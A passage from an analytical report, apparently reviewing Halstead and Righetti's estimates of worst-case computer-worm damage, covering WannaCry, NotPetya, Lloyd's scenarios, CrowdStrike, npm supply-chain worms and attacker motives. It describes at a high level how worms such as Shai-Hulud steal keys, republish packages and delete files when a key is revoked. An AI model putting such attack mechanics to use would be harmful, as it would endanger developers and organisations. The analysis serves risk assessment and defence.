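| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion | 736,000 |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion | 2 million |
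| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion | 23 million |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion | 65 million |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | 210 million |

The correction matters only in the last few hours, when it roughly halves the number of infections. That would still leave a loss of about $1.8 trillion. Using $1 billion for WannaCry's actual cost, as Halstead and Righetti do in their summary, would halve every loss in the table again.

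The assumed doubling time of 1.2 hours does not fit the outbreak. At that rate, WannaCry would have needed about 21 hours to grow from one machine to 230,000, but it reached that number in seven. It must have started on thousands of machines or spread faster at first. If it doubled every 25 minutes throughout, it would have reached the numbers in the table in about a third of the time, leaving defenders less time to react. If it started fast and had slowed to 1.2 hours per doubling by the afternoon, it might have kept slowing, in which case the table's numbers are too high.

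The experiments by Chernikova and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti cite for exponential growth, cannot settle this, because they covered only a local network.

The time of day is another reason for doubt. WannaCry stopped just after 4 p.m. on a Friday in Britain, so another 13 hours would have taken it to early Saturday morning. Many European office computers would have been off.

A less extreme scenario is WannaCry without its kill switch. Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch protected 2 to 3 million systems, many of them over the following two weeks. At the same cost per machine as the infections that did occur, infecting those systems would have added $17 billion to $26 billion in damage. This estimate leaves out the machines that those systems would have attacked in turn, but it reflects the patching that people had actually done. Losses in the hundreds of billions would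 require a worm that exploits a flaw with no patch.

### Extrapolating from NotPetya

Another method scales up NotPetya's effect on Ukraine, whose finance minister put the damage at 0.5 percent of GDP. The same share of world output, which was $81.7 trillion in 2017, would be $408 billion. This assumes that a worm could hit every country as hard as NotPetya hit Ukraine, where the attackers controlled the updates of a program that almost every taxpaying company used.

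The other method uses an official's statement that NotPetya had damaged 5 percent of Ukraine's computers beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti apply this rate to about 2 billion computers worldwide, at $500 for each replacement. That comes to about 100 million computers and $50 billion, but they mistakenly report $25 billion.

Halstead and Righetti say this method underestimates the damage because it counts only the cost of replacing computers. It could also overstate that cost, since a company can often reinstall the software on a wiped computer instead of buying a new one. The two Ukrainian figures come from the same news article, and neither official is known to have published a calculation, so the second result is weak support for the first.

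### Why $100 billion

The fourth method uses the Lloyd's scenarios unchanged. Halstead and Righetti consider the $85 billion version the closest to a worst-case WannaCry, although it attacks software on 43 percent of devices and WannaCry could attack only about 20 percent of computers. However, the Lloyd's worm needs somebody to open an attachment, which WannaCry did not.

They distrust the higher results of their own extrapolations for two reasons. The longer an outbreak lasts, the more machines people patch or disconnect, which they think makes a loss above $200 billion less plausible. Costs also grow more slowly than infections, partly because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when further machines fail, and partly because technicians can reuse the same repairs. This makes them doubt losses above $100 billion. The Lloyd's scenarios support the second reason, with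 a loss of about $2,600 to $2,800 per machine, compared with the roughly $17,000 they estimate for NotPetya.

They conclude that damage in 2017 could have been on the order of $100 billion. This estimate is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but they did not calculate it from a single model. They also write that the Lloyd's scenarios point to losses near $100 billion and not much higher, although two of the three scenarios are well above that.

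Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had infected, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting many others. A worm would have to be more complex than those of 2017 to get past that software. They therefore treat a loss like 2017's worst case as near the top of what is feasible now. They admit it is hard to know how well these defences would work against a worm nobody has seen, especially without access to classified information.

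Other experts expect more infections. *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, a survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists by the risk-modelling company CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re, found that most thought a severe outbreak could infect a quarter of the world's systems, with "only 15%" fully compromised. If that means 15 percent of all systems, it would be 300 million out of 2 billion computers, four times as many as in the worst Lloyd's scenario, and the loss would be $780 billion at $2,600 per machine. If it means 15 percent of the infected systems, it would be 75 million computers, almost the same number as in the Lloyd's scenario, and the loss would be $195 billion. The experts did not think any outbreak could fully compromise more than half of all systems.

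### Compared with actual losses and world output

The table compares these estimates with the probable costs of the two 2017 worms. It uses 2017 world output throughout and does not adjust for inflation.

| Worm or estimate | Loss, $ billion | Multiple of NotPetya | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, actual | 1–4 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.001–0.005% |
| NotPetya, actual | about 10 | 1 | 0.01% |
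| Weaver and Paxson, United States only | 52–103 | 5–10 | 0.06–0.13% |
| Lloyd's scenarios of 2019 | 85–193 | 9–19 | 0.1–0.24% |
| Replacing 5% of the world's computers | 50 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Ukraine's loss applied to the world | 408 | 41 | 0.5% |
| WannaCry with 13 more hours, all machines unpatched | 3,900 | 390 | 4.8% |
| Halstead and Righetti's judgement for 2017 | about 100 | 10 | 0.12% |
| Halstead and Righetti's range for today | 10–150 | 1–15 | 0.01–0.18% |

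Only the longest WannaCry extrapolation reaches the scale of a global recession like the one in 2020, when the world economy shrank by about 3 percent. It is also the least credible figure in the table, because it would require more infections than there were vulnerable machines.

The worst case would therefore probably have been about ten times as damaging as NotPetya and 25 to 100 times as damaging as WannaCry. These multiples are uncertain because the actual losses are uncertain. If NotPetya cost only $2 billion, the worst case would have been 50 times as damaging.

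### Larger scenarios without a worm

Some of the most widely quoted figures for a cyber catastrophe come from scenarios that don't involve a worm. In one, from Lloyd's (2023), attackers disrupt a major payments system, causing a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.3 percent chance of happening within five years and the most extreme a 0.12 percent chance.

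The $3.5 trillion estimate is not comparable with the $193 billion estimate from 2019. The older study adds up lost business, clean-up and ransoms, while the newer one measures the shortfall in world GDP over several years. The newer scenario also does not depend on infecting tens of millions of machines, because so many businesses need the same payments system.

Lloyd's and the risk-modelling firm Cyence published an earlier pair of scenarios in July 2017. Intelligent Insurer's *Big cyber attack could cost $53bn in economic losses, Lloyd's warns* describes one in which hackers take down a cloud provider, a company that runs other firms' computing, causing $53 billion in losses. This is not a worm scenario either. The other scenario, with losses of $28.7 billion, is closer to one because it involves attacks on an operating system that many businesses use.

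Such figures are very uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017) reports that losses from the cloud attack could reach $121 billion. It also gives Cyence's early estimate of NotPetya's cost, $850 million. Eight companies alone later reported combined losses of more than twice that, so professional modellers can also underestimate losses.

### What the models leave out

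The worm models count damage to businesses that lose their computers and, in some cases, to their customers and suppliers. Weaver and Paxson excluded knock-on losses and any effect on critical infrastructure. The 2019 Lloyd's study left out government bodies, though it said the worm would probably infect them. Halstead and Righetti considered only economic damage, not effects on national security or relations between states.

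The most important omission is the spread of failures from one essential service to another. Suppose a worm stops a regional power company. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for some hours and then stop working. Card payments fail, fuel stations cannot pump, and lorries stop delivering even to supermarkets whose computers the worm never infected. The power company's repair crews have trouble getting phone service and fuel, which prolongs the blackout. A model that multiplies infected machines by a cost per machine cannot represent this feedback loop.

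The Lloyd's study includes indirect losses by applying a multiplier to each industry's direct loss. It uses data on trade between industries, but the indirect loss stays at 44 or 45 percent of the direct loss in all three versions, so doubling the number of infected companies hardly changes the indirect loss per infected company. In reality, that loss would probably rise, because fewer customers could switch to an uninfected supplier.

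Recovery would also be slower if everyone needed help at the same time. Maersk brought in 10,000 extra people for about 62,000 infected machines. At that ratio, recovering the 30 million machines in the mildest Lloyd's scenario would take almost 5 million extra people.

Other omissions make the damage estimate too high. People improvise and authorities can suspend rules, as both did during Maersk's recovery. Donelan compared the rush for replacement computers to a supermarket selling out of milk and bread before a snowstorm, and asked whether people then starve or buy something else. When a shortage lasts a few days, they mostly buy something else. No past worm has caused a shortage that lasted for weeks and affected power, payments and food together, so it is unclear how well people would adapt to one.

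Insurers and governments have begun to pay more attention to such connections. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, which examined the risks that 91 large American companies disclose. The average number of links that companies drew between their risks rose by 24 percent between 2019 and 2026, though what companies write in their filings may have changed more than the connections themselves. The study also concludes that extreme cyber losses, in which one event hits very many policyholders, exceed what private insurers can bear.

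Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the G7's finance ministers have approved exercises to simulate AI-driven attacks on banks. Such exercises can show which decisions officials would have to make but cannot measure how long shops and fuel stations would keep running without payments.

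## Did peak damage grow as societies came to depend on computers?

NotPetya, the costliest worm of 2017, did far more damage than the Morris worm of 1988, even relative to the size of the economy. It cost about 0.01 percent of a year's world output, while Morris cost at most 0.0002 percent of a year's US output. The loss figures for the years between are too poor to show whether damage rose steadily or peaked around 2004. Major outbreaks became much rarer after 2004, and no worm since 2017 seems to have cost anywhere near as much as NotPetya.

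### The main outbreaks compared

In the table, a question mark means a figure is based on poor data. Loss per machine is the total loss divided by the number of infected machines, not adjusted for inflation. The last column uses US output for Morris, because the Internet was mostly American then, and world output for the other worms.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Share of the Internet or of vulnerable machines | Loss | Loss per machine | Loss as a share of output |
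|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 3,000 ? | 5% of the Internet ? | $0.2–10 million ? | $70–3,300 ? | 0.000004–0.0002% ? |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | 50 million ? | unknown | under $1 billion to $15 billion ? | under $20 to $300 ? | under 0.003% to 0.04% ? |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | 60% to nearly all vulnerable servers ? | $0.5–2.6 billion ? | $1,400–7,300 ? | 0.002–0.008% ? |
| Slammer, 2003 | 75,000–160,000 | over 90% of vulnerable machines | up to $0.75 billion ? | up to $10,000 ? | up to 0.002% ? |
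| SoBig, 2003 | 1 million to tens of millions ? | unknown | $0.5–37 billion ? | unknown | 0.001–0.09% ? |
| MyDoom, 2004 | 500,000 ? | unknown | $4–38.5 billion ? | $8,000–77,000 ? | 0.009–0.09% ? |
| Conficker, 2008–09 | 5 million or more ? | unknown | $0.2–3 billion ? | $40–600 ? | 0.0003–0.005% ? |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | 100,000 | unknown | under $0.8 billion ? | under $8,000 ? | up to 0.001% ? |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 ? | 0.06% of computers with a vulnerable Windows version, patched or not ? | $1–4 billion ? | $4,000–17,000 ? | 0.001–0.005% ? |
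| NotPetya, 2017 | 670,000 ? | 0.03% of the world's computers ? | $2 billion to $10 billion ? | $3,000–17,000 ? | 0.002–0.01% ? |

Only Code Red, Slammer and Stuxnet have infection counts based on good measurements. Of the loss estimates, only the lower one for NotPetya is based on what companies reported. Press reports put WannaCry's losses at either $4 billion or $8 billion and attribute both figures to the risk-modelling firm Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find a calculation behind either.

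Dividing losses by infections reveals some of the least reliable figures. Halstead and Righetti list about 500,000 infections for MyDoom, so mi2g's estimate of $38.5 billion in losses works out to $77,000 per machine, for a worm that mainly sent email and flooded websites. Either the loss estimate is much too high or the infection count is much too low.

### From Morris to NotPetya

The highest credible estimate of the Morris worm's damage is $10 million, or about 0.0002 percent of US output in 1988 (about $5.2 trillion). NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about 0.012 percent of world output in 2017 (about $82 trillion), a share about 60 times as large.

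The ratio is very uncertain. It would be about 13 if NotPetya cost only $2 billion, and more than 3,000 if Morris cost only $200,000. Measuring Morris against world output would widen the gap further, so the worst outbreak of 2017 was probably at least ten times as costly, relative to the economy, as Morris was in 1988. This is unsurprising, since the Internet of 1988 mainly linked research centres.

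Two points cannot show what happened between them, and the early loss estimates are uncertain enough to fit almost any trend. If MyDoom caused $38.5 billion in damage, that was 0.09 percent of world output in 2004, seven times NotPetya's share, and damage relative to output peaked that year and then fell. If the true loss was a tenth of that, the two worms did about equal damage relative to output. If it was a hundredth, NotPetya was clearly worse. Errors that large are plausible for these years, so any trend line would depend mostly on which estimates were used.

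Their own rough correction puts the cost of all major attacks in 2003 at $4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of world output. NotPetya alone cost about the same share.

### Did each infected machine matter more?

Higher infection counts do not explain why the later worms cost more. ILOVEYOU reached about 75 times as many computers as NotPetya. At NotPetya's cost of $17,000 per computer, ILOVEYOU would have cost $850 billion, or about 2.5 percent of world output in 2000, and nobody has suggested a loss that large. Reach also fell as a share of all computers. Morris infected perhaps 5 percent of the Internet, while each of the 2017 worms infected less than 0.1 percent of the world's computers.

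The high losses of 2017 therefore came from a high loss per machine. Growing dependence on computers is one possible reason, but the worms also differed in what they did and whom they hit. ILOVEYOU permanently corrupted documents and sent passwords to its creator, but it left most computers usable. NotPetya made whole disks unreadable across entire companies, which had to stop work.

Conficker helps distinguish between these explanations. If dependence were the main cause, Conficker should have cost clearly more per machine than ILOVEYOU, which came eight years earlier. Conficker's range is $40 to $600 and ILOVEYOU's is roughly $20 to $300, but both are too rough to show a difference. Morris also suggests that dependence was not the main cause, because its upper estimate of $3,300 per machine would be nearly $7,000 in 2017 dollars, which is within WannaCry's range. What a worm did and whose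 machines it hit seem to have mattered more than the year.

The $17,000 figure is also weak evidence, because the figure for WannaCry is NotPetya's average reused as an upper limit. Maersk's reported loss works out to about $4,000 to $6,000 per machine, depending on the count of machines.

### The CrowdStrike failure

A failure in July 2024 gives a cleaner test of dependence on computers, because it involved no attacker and destroyed no data. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, and Windows computers that received it crashed and could not restart normally. The update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

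Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, leaving out Microsoft. About 125 of them suffered losses, averaging $44 million each. The losses were very uneven:

| Sector | Estimated loss | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.94 billion | the largest loss of any sector |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | with health care, 57% of the loss but 20% of revenue |
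| Airlines (6 companies) | $860 million | 0.46% of a year's revenue |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million | 0.001% of a year's revenue |

Relative to revenue, the airlines lost over 400 times as much as the manufacturers. An airline that cannot check in passengers has to cancel the flight, but a factory can often keep running without some of its office computers or make up lost production later.

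Parametrix's chief executive said the worldwide loss could reach $15 billion, Neowin reported. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published the American estimate five days after the failure, so these numbers come from a model, not company accounts. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the American loss. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube later also estimated that most of the damage was uninsured, according to Gorelick (2024).

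The disruption lasted for days. CrowdStrike said later in July that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, were back online. If that percentage included sensors on machines that had never crashed, more than 3 percent of the crashed machines would still have been out of service. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud services. Technicians often had to repair these computers one at a time.

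A loss of $15 billion works out to about $1,800 per machine, and to 0.014 percent of world output in 2024. Relative to the economy, an accident that destroyed no data therefore cost about as much as NotPetya, but it affected 13 times as many machines. This suggests that much of NotPetya's cost per machine came from wrecked systems and slow recovery, although the NotPetya estimate also includes losses to customers, which Parametrix's American figure leaves out.

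The most similar earlier case is Slammer, which also delayed flights and stopped cash machines without destroying data. The highest estimate of its losses, $750 million, was about 0.002 percent of world output, a seventh of CrowdStrike's share. CrowdStrike's larger loss shows how many organisations had come to depend on the same supplier, whose mistake stopped 8.5 million machines, most of them owned by businesses, in 78 minutes. Because the update crashed at least 50 times as many computers as Slammer affected, the larger loss is not evidence that each computer had become more important.

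### Fewer major outbreaks after 2004

Halstead and Righetti count 17 major worms between 1999 and 2023, using Johansmeyer's dataset without Stuxnet. The right-hand column of this table covers only those with at least a million infections.

| Period | Major worms | With at least 1 million infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 13 | 6 |
| 2005–2009 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010–2016 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 0 |
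| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of listed worms fell from about two a year before 2005 to about one every five years afterwards. Some of this decline may not be real, because a worm needs an estimated loss of at least $800 million to be on the list, and inflated estimates were most common before 2005. For example, the list includes Mimail, a 2003 email worm with about 21,000 infections, so each infection would have had to cost at least $38,000.

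Figures in Halstead and Righetti's appendix give reason to think that the exaggeration grew over time, although they say they found no reason to think it changed. Losses from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003 by mi2g's figures, but only 1.6-fold in the survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. An error that grows this quickly would push more worms over the threshold in later years.

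The infection counts, which do not depend on loss estimates, still support the decline. Six worms infected a million or more machines between 2000 and 2004. Only two did later, the Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008, and none has since, according to this list. The counts are rough, and the list could miss a widespread worm that nobody thought costly, but a drop this large is probably real. Halstead and Righetti attribute it mainly to better security, including email filtering and automatic patching.

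### Worms in software packages

Self-spreading attacks became common again in 2025, in a different form. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public collections such as npm, which serves the programming language JavaScript. One popular package can be part of thousands of other programs.

The Shai-Hulud worm began spreading through npm in September 2025. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for passwords and access keys. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds itself to every package the developer can publish and releases each one as a new version. Anyone who installs one of those versions can then pass the worm on. Spafford's definitions would make Shai-Hulud partly a virus, because it attaches itself to other software, but security companies call it a worm.

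The second wave, in November 2025, has the best infection count. *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, from the security company Wiz, reports more than 12,000 infected machines, which Wiz considers almost all the victims. The worm posted stolen data in public project folders on the code-hosting site GitHub, so researchers could count victims from that data. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* identifies 1,195 affected organisations, including banks and government bodies.

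Most of the spread happened on the first day, when Wiz recorded over 25,000 of these folders. Another 100 to 200 appeared every day for a month, even though npm had removed the infected packages. More than 90 percent of these late infections came from one add-on for code editors. Its distributor had withdrawn the infected version but had not published a newer one for developers' machines to update to. A clean release on 24 December nearly ended the outbreak.

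The only large loss with a known link to that wave is a theft of $7 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency service. The company said it was highly confident that the theft was likely related to the worm, which had stolen keys for publishing the company's browser extension. The loss is about $600 for each of 12,000 machines, and less than a thousandth of NotPetya's. The total cost must be higher, because it includes clean-up, and about half the stolen cloud credentials still worked a month later.

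Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes five further waves between April and June 2026. On 19 May, attackers used one stolen account to publish 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour. A week earlier, somebody had published the worm's source code, which let other attackers make their own variants. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such attacks as ordinary.

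ChainDrop, a variant that broke out on 4 August 2026, has the largest headline number. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installs a month. That figure is how often people and automated systems normally install those packages, not how many machines caught the worm. One company's build system may install the same package thousands of times, and many projects stay on an older version.

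Sources disagree even on the number of packages. Microsoft found more than 400. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security firm SafeDep had verified 79 and suspected 353, while the firm Aikido counted at least 868. Some totals count versions instead of packages, such as the 1,300 in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). None of these accounts gives the number of infected machines or the loss in dollars.

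These worms follow fixed instructions and do not need an AI model to spread. ChainDrop plants files in the settings of the AI coding tool Claude Code, but only so that opening a project can restart the worm.

Their main purpose is theft, though some versions can also destroy data. The one released on 11 May 2026 checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub key still worked. If the owner had cancelled the key, which is the usual first response to a theft, the worm deleted all the files in the user's home folder. The check ran for only 24 hours. Microsoft found a similar feature in ChainDrop.

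## Was the damage limited by attackers' aims, by bugs and luck, or by defence?

In most outbreaks the attackers' aims limited the damage more than anything else, because the worm either had no code for destroying data or used it only on a narrow target. Errors and luck were the main limit in one major case, WannaCry. Defence did little to limit the damage once a fast worm was spreading, but after 2003 it made large outbreaks much rarer.

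The table shows what limited the damage from each of the main outbreaks. D (documented) means the code, a measurement or a record shows the limit. I (inferred) means the entry depends on a judgement about motives or about what would otherwise have happened. An error is a mistake in the worm, and luck is a circumstance that neither the attackers nor the defenders arranged. A dash means there is no good evidence that the factor mattered.

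| Outbreak | Aim | Error | Luck | Defence | Small vulnerable population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | no destructive code (D) | overload exposed it (D) | – | quick clean-up (D) | two types of computer (D) |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | showing off (I) | – | – | – | – |
| Code Red, 2001 | no destructive code (D) | faulty first version, fixed target address (D) | – | patching after the first wave (I) | under a million servers (I) |
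| Slammer, 2003 | no payload (D) | its own traffic slowed it (D) | weekend release (I) | – | 75,000 to 160,000 machines (I) |
| SoBig, 2003, and MyDoom, 2004 | spam and website floods (I) | – | – | – | – |
| Witty, 2004 | – | – | – | – | 12,000 machines (D) |
| Conficker, 2008 | profit (I) | – | – | blocked domains (I) | – |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | one plant (D) | – | – | – | – |
| WannaCry, 2017 | ransom (I) | unregistered kill switch (D) | a researcher registered it within hours (D) | two months of patching (I) | – |
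| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukraine (I) | – | one surviving server at Maersk (D) | backups (D) | networks linked to Ukrainian tax software (D) |

Witty is the clearest exception, because only its small vulnerable population kept the total damage down.

A missing payload is weak evidence about an attacker's aims. Slammer had none, but its author is unknown and may have left it out for speed or for lack of interest.

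### What the attackers wanted

Halstead and Righetti looked for the motives behind 17 major worms. The makers of four clearly wanted money, and those of SoBig and MyDoom may have too. NotPetya and Yaha had narrow targets; Indian hackers aimed Yaha at Pakistani websites. Only Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser, a 2004 worm that clogged networks, may have been attempts at broad destruction, and all four cases are doubtful. The motives for the other five are unknown.

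Halstead and Righetti suspect that those five were also meant to destroy or to show off, since none had an obvious way of earning money. That could raise the number of worms meant to destroy to nine. But only two of the nine, ILOVEYOU and the 2001 email worm SirCam, had code for damaging data, and a bug kept SirCam's from working properly. Someone who wanted to do as much harm as possible would be unlikely to leave such code out, so most of the people who wrote these worms probably wanted disruption or attention.

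Professional criminals have reasons to avoid attention. A worm reaches more victims than a targeted attack, but it also draws more foreign police and may infect computers in the country that shelters the gang. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, yet it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline, which did not involve a worm, caused a diplomatic incident.

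Worms have also made little money. WannaCry's Bitcoin addresses received about $250,000. North Korean hackers made far more from targeted thefts, taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, the latter up to 6,000 times WannaCry's total.

States fear that a worm will harm them or their allies. NotPetya hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, and led to American sanctions. Releasing a worm also reveals the exploit it uses. The NSA spied with EternalBlue for at least five years, which it could not have done after releasing the exploit in a worm. These reasons for restraint are weaker for a state at war, or for one as isolated as North Korea, though a North Korean worm could still hit China, its main trading partner.

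The people most willing to release a destructive worm therefore seem to be the least able to build one. Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness and ability, and put the same questions to four security experts and 13 people with strong forecasting records. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the three groups' medians, assuming that AI got no better than it was in 2025. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the user, gives high privileges and works on widely used software.

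| Attacker | Chance that at least one would be willing in a given year | Chance of being able to develop an elite exploit | Chance of being able to build the rest of the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90–99% | about 0% | 0–1% |
| Professional working alone | 85–99% | 0–0.5% | 0–8% |
| Team of 10 | 4–90% | 1–25% | 5–50% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4–57% | 27–70% | 55–100% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3–35% | 94–95% | 98–100% |

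The estimates for teams differ too widely to show much about how far criminals and states would hold back. The figures for lone professionals also need care, because Halstead and Righetti treat everyone in a group as equally able. Their own estimate of 0.1 percent is therefore roughly the chance that the whole group can develop such an exploit. If skill varies and 0.1 percent of these hackers can do it, that would be 10 to 100 people out of the 10,000 to 100,000 thought to exist.

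### Speed, intensity and control

Secrecy may limit attackers too. The security scholar Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hidden operations trade off speed, intensity and control over what happens. Speed is the time from the start of preparation to the effect, and intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets.

His argument starts from the fact that hackers work through somebody else's computers. As he explains in a shorter version for Lawfare, an owner who notices them has a fairly simple defence, which is to cancel the stolen logins, patch the flaw and remove the program. Hackers therefore have to stay hidden while they learn how an unfamiliar system works, which takes time. Reaching more machines makes discovery more likely, and a system they only partly understand may react in ways they did not expect. Improving any one of speed, intensity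 and control tends to worsen the others, so an attacker can maximise two at most.

Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine, mostly by Sandworm, the military intelligence hackers behind NotPetya. Sandworm spent 31 months preparing a 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid that could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but it failed because they got the network addresses wrong. NotPetya took six months to prepare and spread to 65 countries. Its successor, Bad Rabbit, took twelve months and hit only about 200 targets. It used reversible encryption and relied on people clicking on a fake software update.

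These cases fit the theory, but there are few of them and control is hard to measure. About 65 percent of Bad Rabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd for an attack that Russian hackers supposedly controlled better. Some of the slowness may also be a choice. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command faces the same trade-off and accepts delays of weeks or months in return for control and intensity, because of habits it inherited from the NSA and not because the technology requires them.

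Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignores several factors when he concludes that hacking has limited use for states. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as their goals become more urgent and important. This dispute is about how useful hacking is, not how much damage it can do. An attacker who does not care whom the worm hits can give up control and keep speed and intensity. The trade-off helps explain why states hold back, but it does not limit how much damage a worm can do.

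### Harder targets after 2003

Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, citing worms as the reason. The next year it turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5 to 90 percent. It also introduced a mail filter in 2003, and a year later the filter was stopping more than 90 percent of spam. Filtering mattered because nine of the 13 major worms before 2005 spread mainly by email.

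The timing fits the drop in major outbreaks after 2004. Malware also took more work to write, with the average effort rising from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018, according to an estimate by Calleja and colleagues (2018), cited by Halstead and Righetti. ILOVEYOU had taken two person-weeks. Some of the decline may still be due to changing aims, as criminals learned that targeted attacks pay better.

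Brokers who sell to governments now pay $1 million to $7 million for a powerful exploit, and one broker's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Because modern software isolates programs from one another, an attacker usually needs a chain of three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. If hobbyists could find such chains, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

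Prices are an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, since they also rise when a successful break-in is worth more. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to make a preliminary count of elite zero-days in real attacks, and found about four between 2020 and 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Either such exploits were already becoming less scarce or defenders had become better at catching them.

### Are powerful exploits the main bottleneck?

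Halstead and Righetti argue that developing an elite exploit is much harder than everything else a destructive worm needs. Their best evidence is the leak of the NSA's tools on 14 April 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya, the only major worms on their list after Conficker, followed within eleven weeks. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools about a month after the leak, but it had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down after the press noticed it.

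The exploit that lets a worm spread can also cost far more than the code that damages files. NSA analysts reportedly needed almost a year to find the flaw behind EternalBlue and write the exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this work cost $182,000 if one person did it and $910,000 if five did. A ready-made program for encrypting or wiping files sells for about $1,000.

The leak's effect is harder to isolate than it seems. Sandworm began developing NotPetya in December 2016, four months before the leak, and may have had the leaked tools by February. NotPetya also did some of its worst damage without them, since it spread through Maersk with a stolen login. Halstead and Righetti themselves mention other ways to build a worm that might not need an elite exploit, such as combining many weaker ones.

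The main objection is that writing a working worm is hard too. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue for free, and by Halstead and Righetti's estimates a great many hobbyists would have been willing to use it. Yet both destructive worms came from states, and one of the worms was full of mistakes. However, amateurs had little time, because most computers would have had the patch within about three months.

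Estimates of the work involved do not settle whether EternalBlue or the rest of WannaCry was harder to build. EternalBlue would have taken 12 to 60 person-months if one to five analysts worked on it for a year. Halstead and Righetti's guesses for the rest of WannaCry run from 3 to 25 person-months, so the two ranges overlap. The exploit was probably the harder part, but someone who was given it would still have had a difficult job left.

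### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The latest test of the defences involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in.

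Details leaked before the fix was ready. PHP's developers released emergency updates on 21 October, and some websites went offline as a precaution, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attack attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the updates came out. On the decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first suspicious request arrived about 16 hours before the fix, and nine addresses attacked within 48 hours. The decoys could record attempts but not show whether they would have succeeded.

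Whittaker considers a wave of mass hacks using the PHP vulnerability largely averted. The security analyst Sanabria wrote in the second week that he had seen no evidence of a breach and that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. These accounts do not support the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), which describes the exploit as ravaging servers.

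Defence deserves only part of the credit. The flaws were very hard to exploit, the two companies with working exploits kept them private, and Sanabria called the outcome lucky so far. The quick response therefore shows that defenders can patch and disconnect on short notice, but not that they would have beaten an attacker who had a working exploit on the first day. The danger also continued after the emergency, because many servers still run outdated versions of PHP. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw in November that reopened the same route.

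### Why even the worst outbreak was recoverable

NotPetya's victims recovered mainly because they had backups, not all of their systems ran Windows, staff could do some of the work by hand, and much of the harm was lost time. An attacker who wanted to prevent recovery could remove some of these advantages more easily than others.

Backups on the same network are the easiest to defeat. Halstead and Righetti point out that a program with an ordinary user's rights may be unable to damage them, but one with an administrator's rights usually can. At Maersk, only a copy of the account system that happened to be offline survived NotPetya. A worm could also delay its damage so that it spreads to more machines and into recent backups. Quietly altering data would be worse, because each new backup would save the errors. An offline copy would survive all of this, but its owner would lose any changes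 made since the backup and would need to know which copy was still clean.

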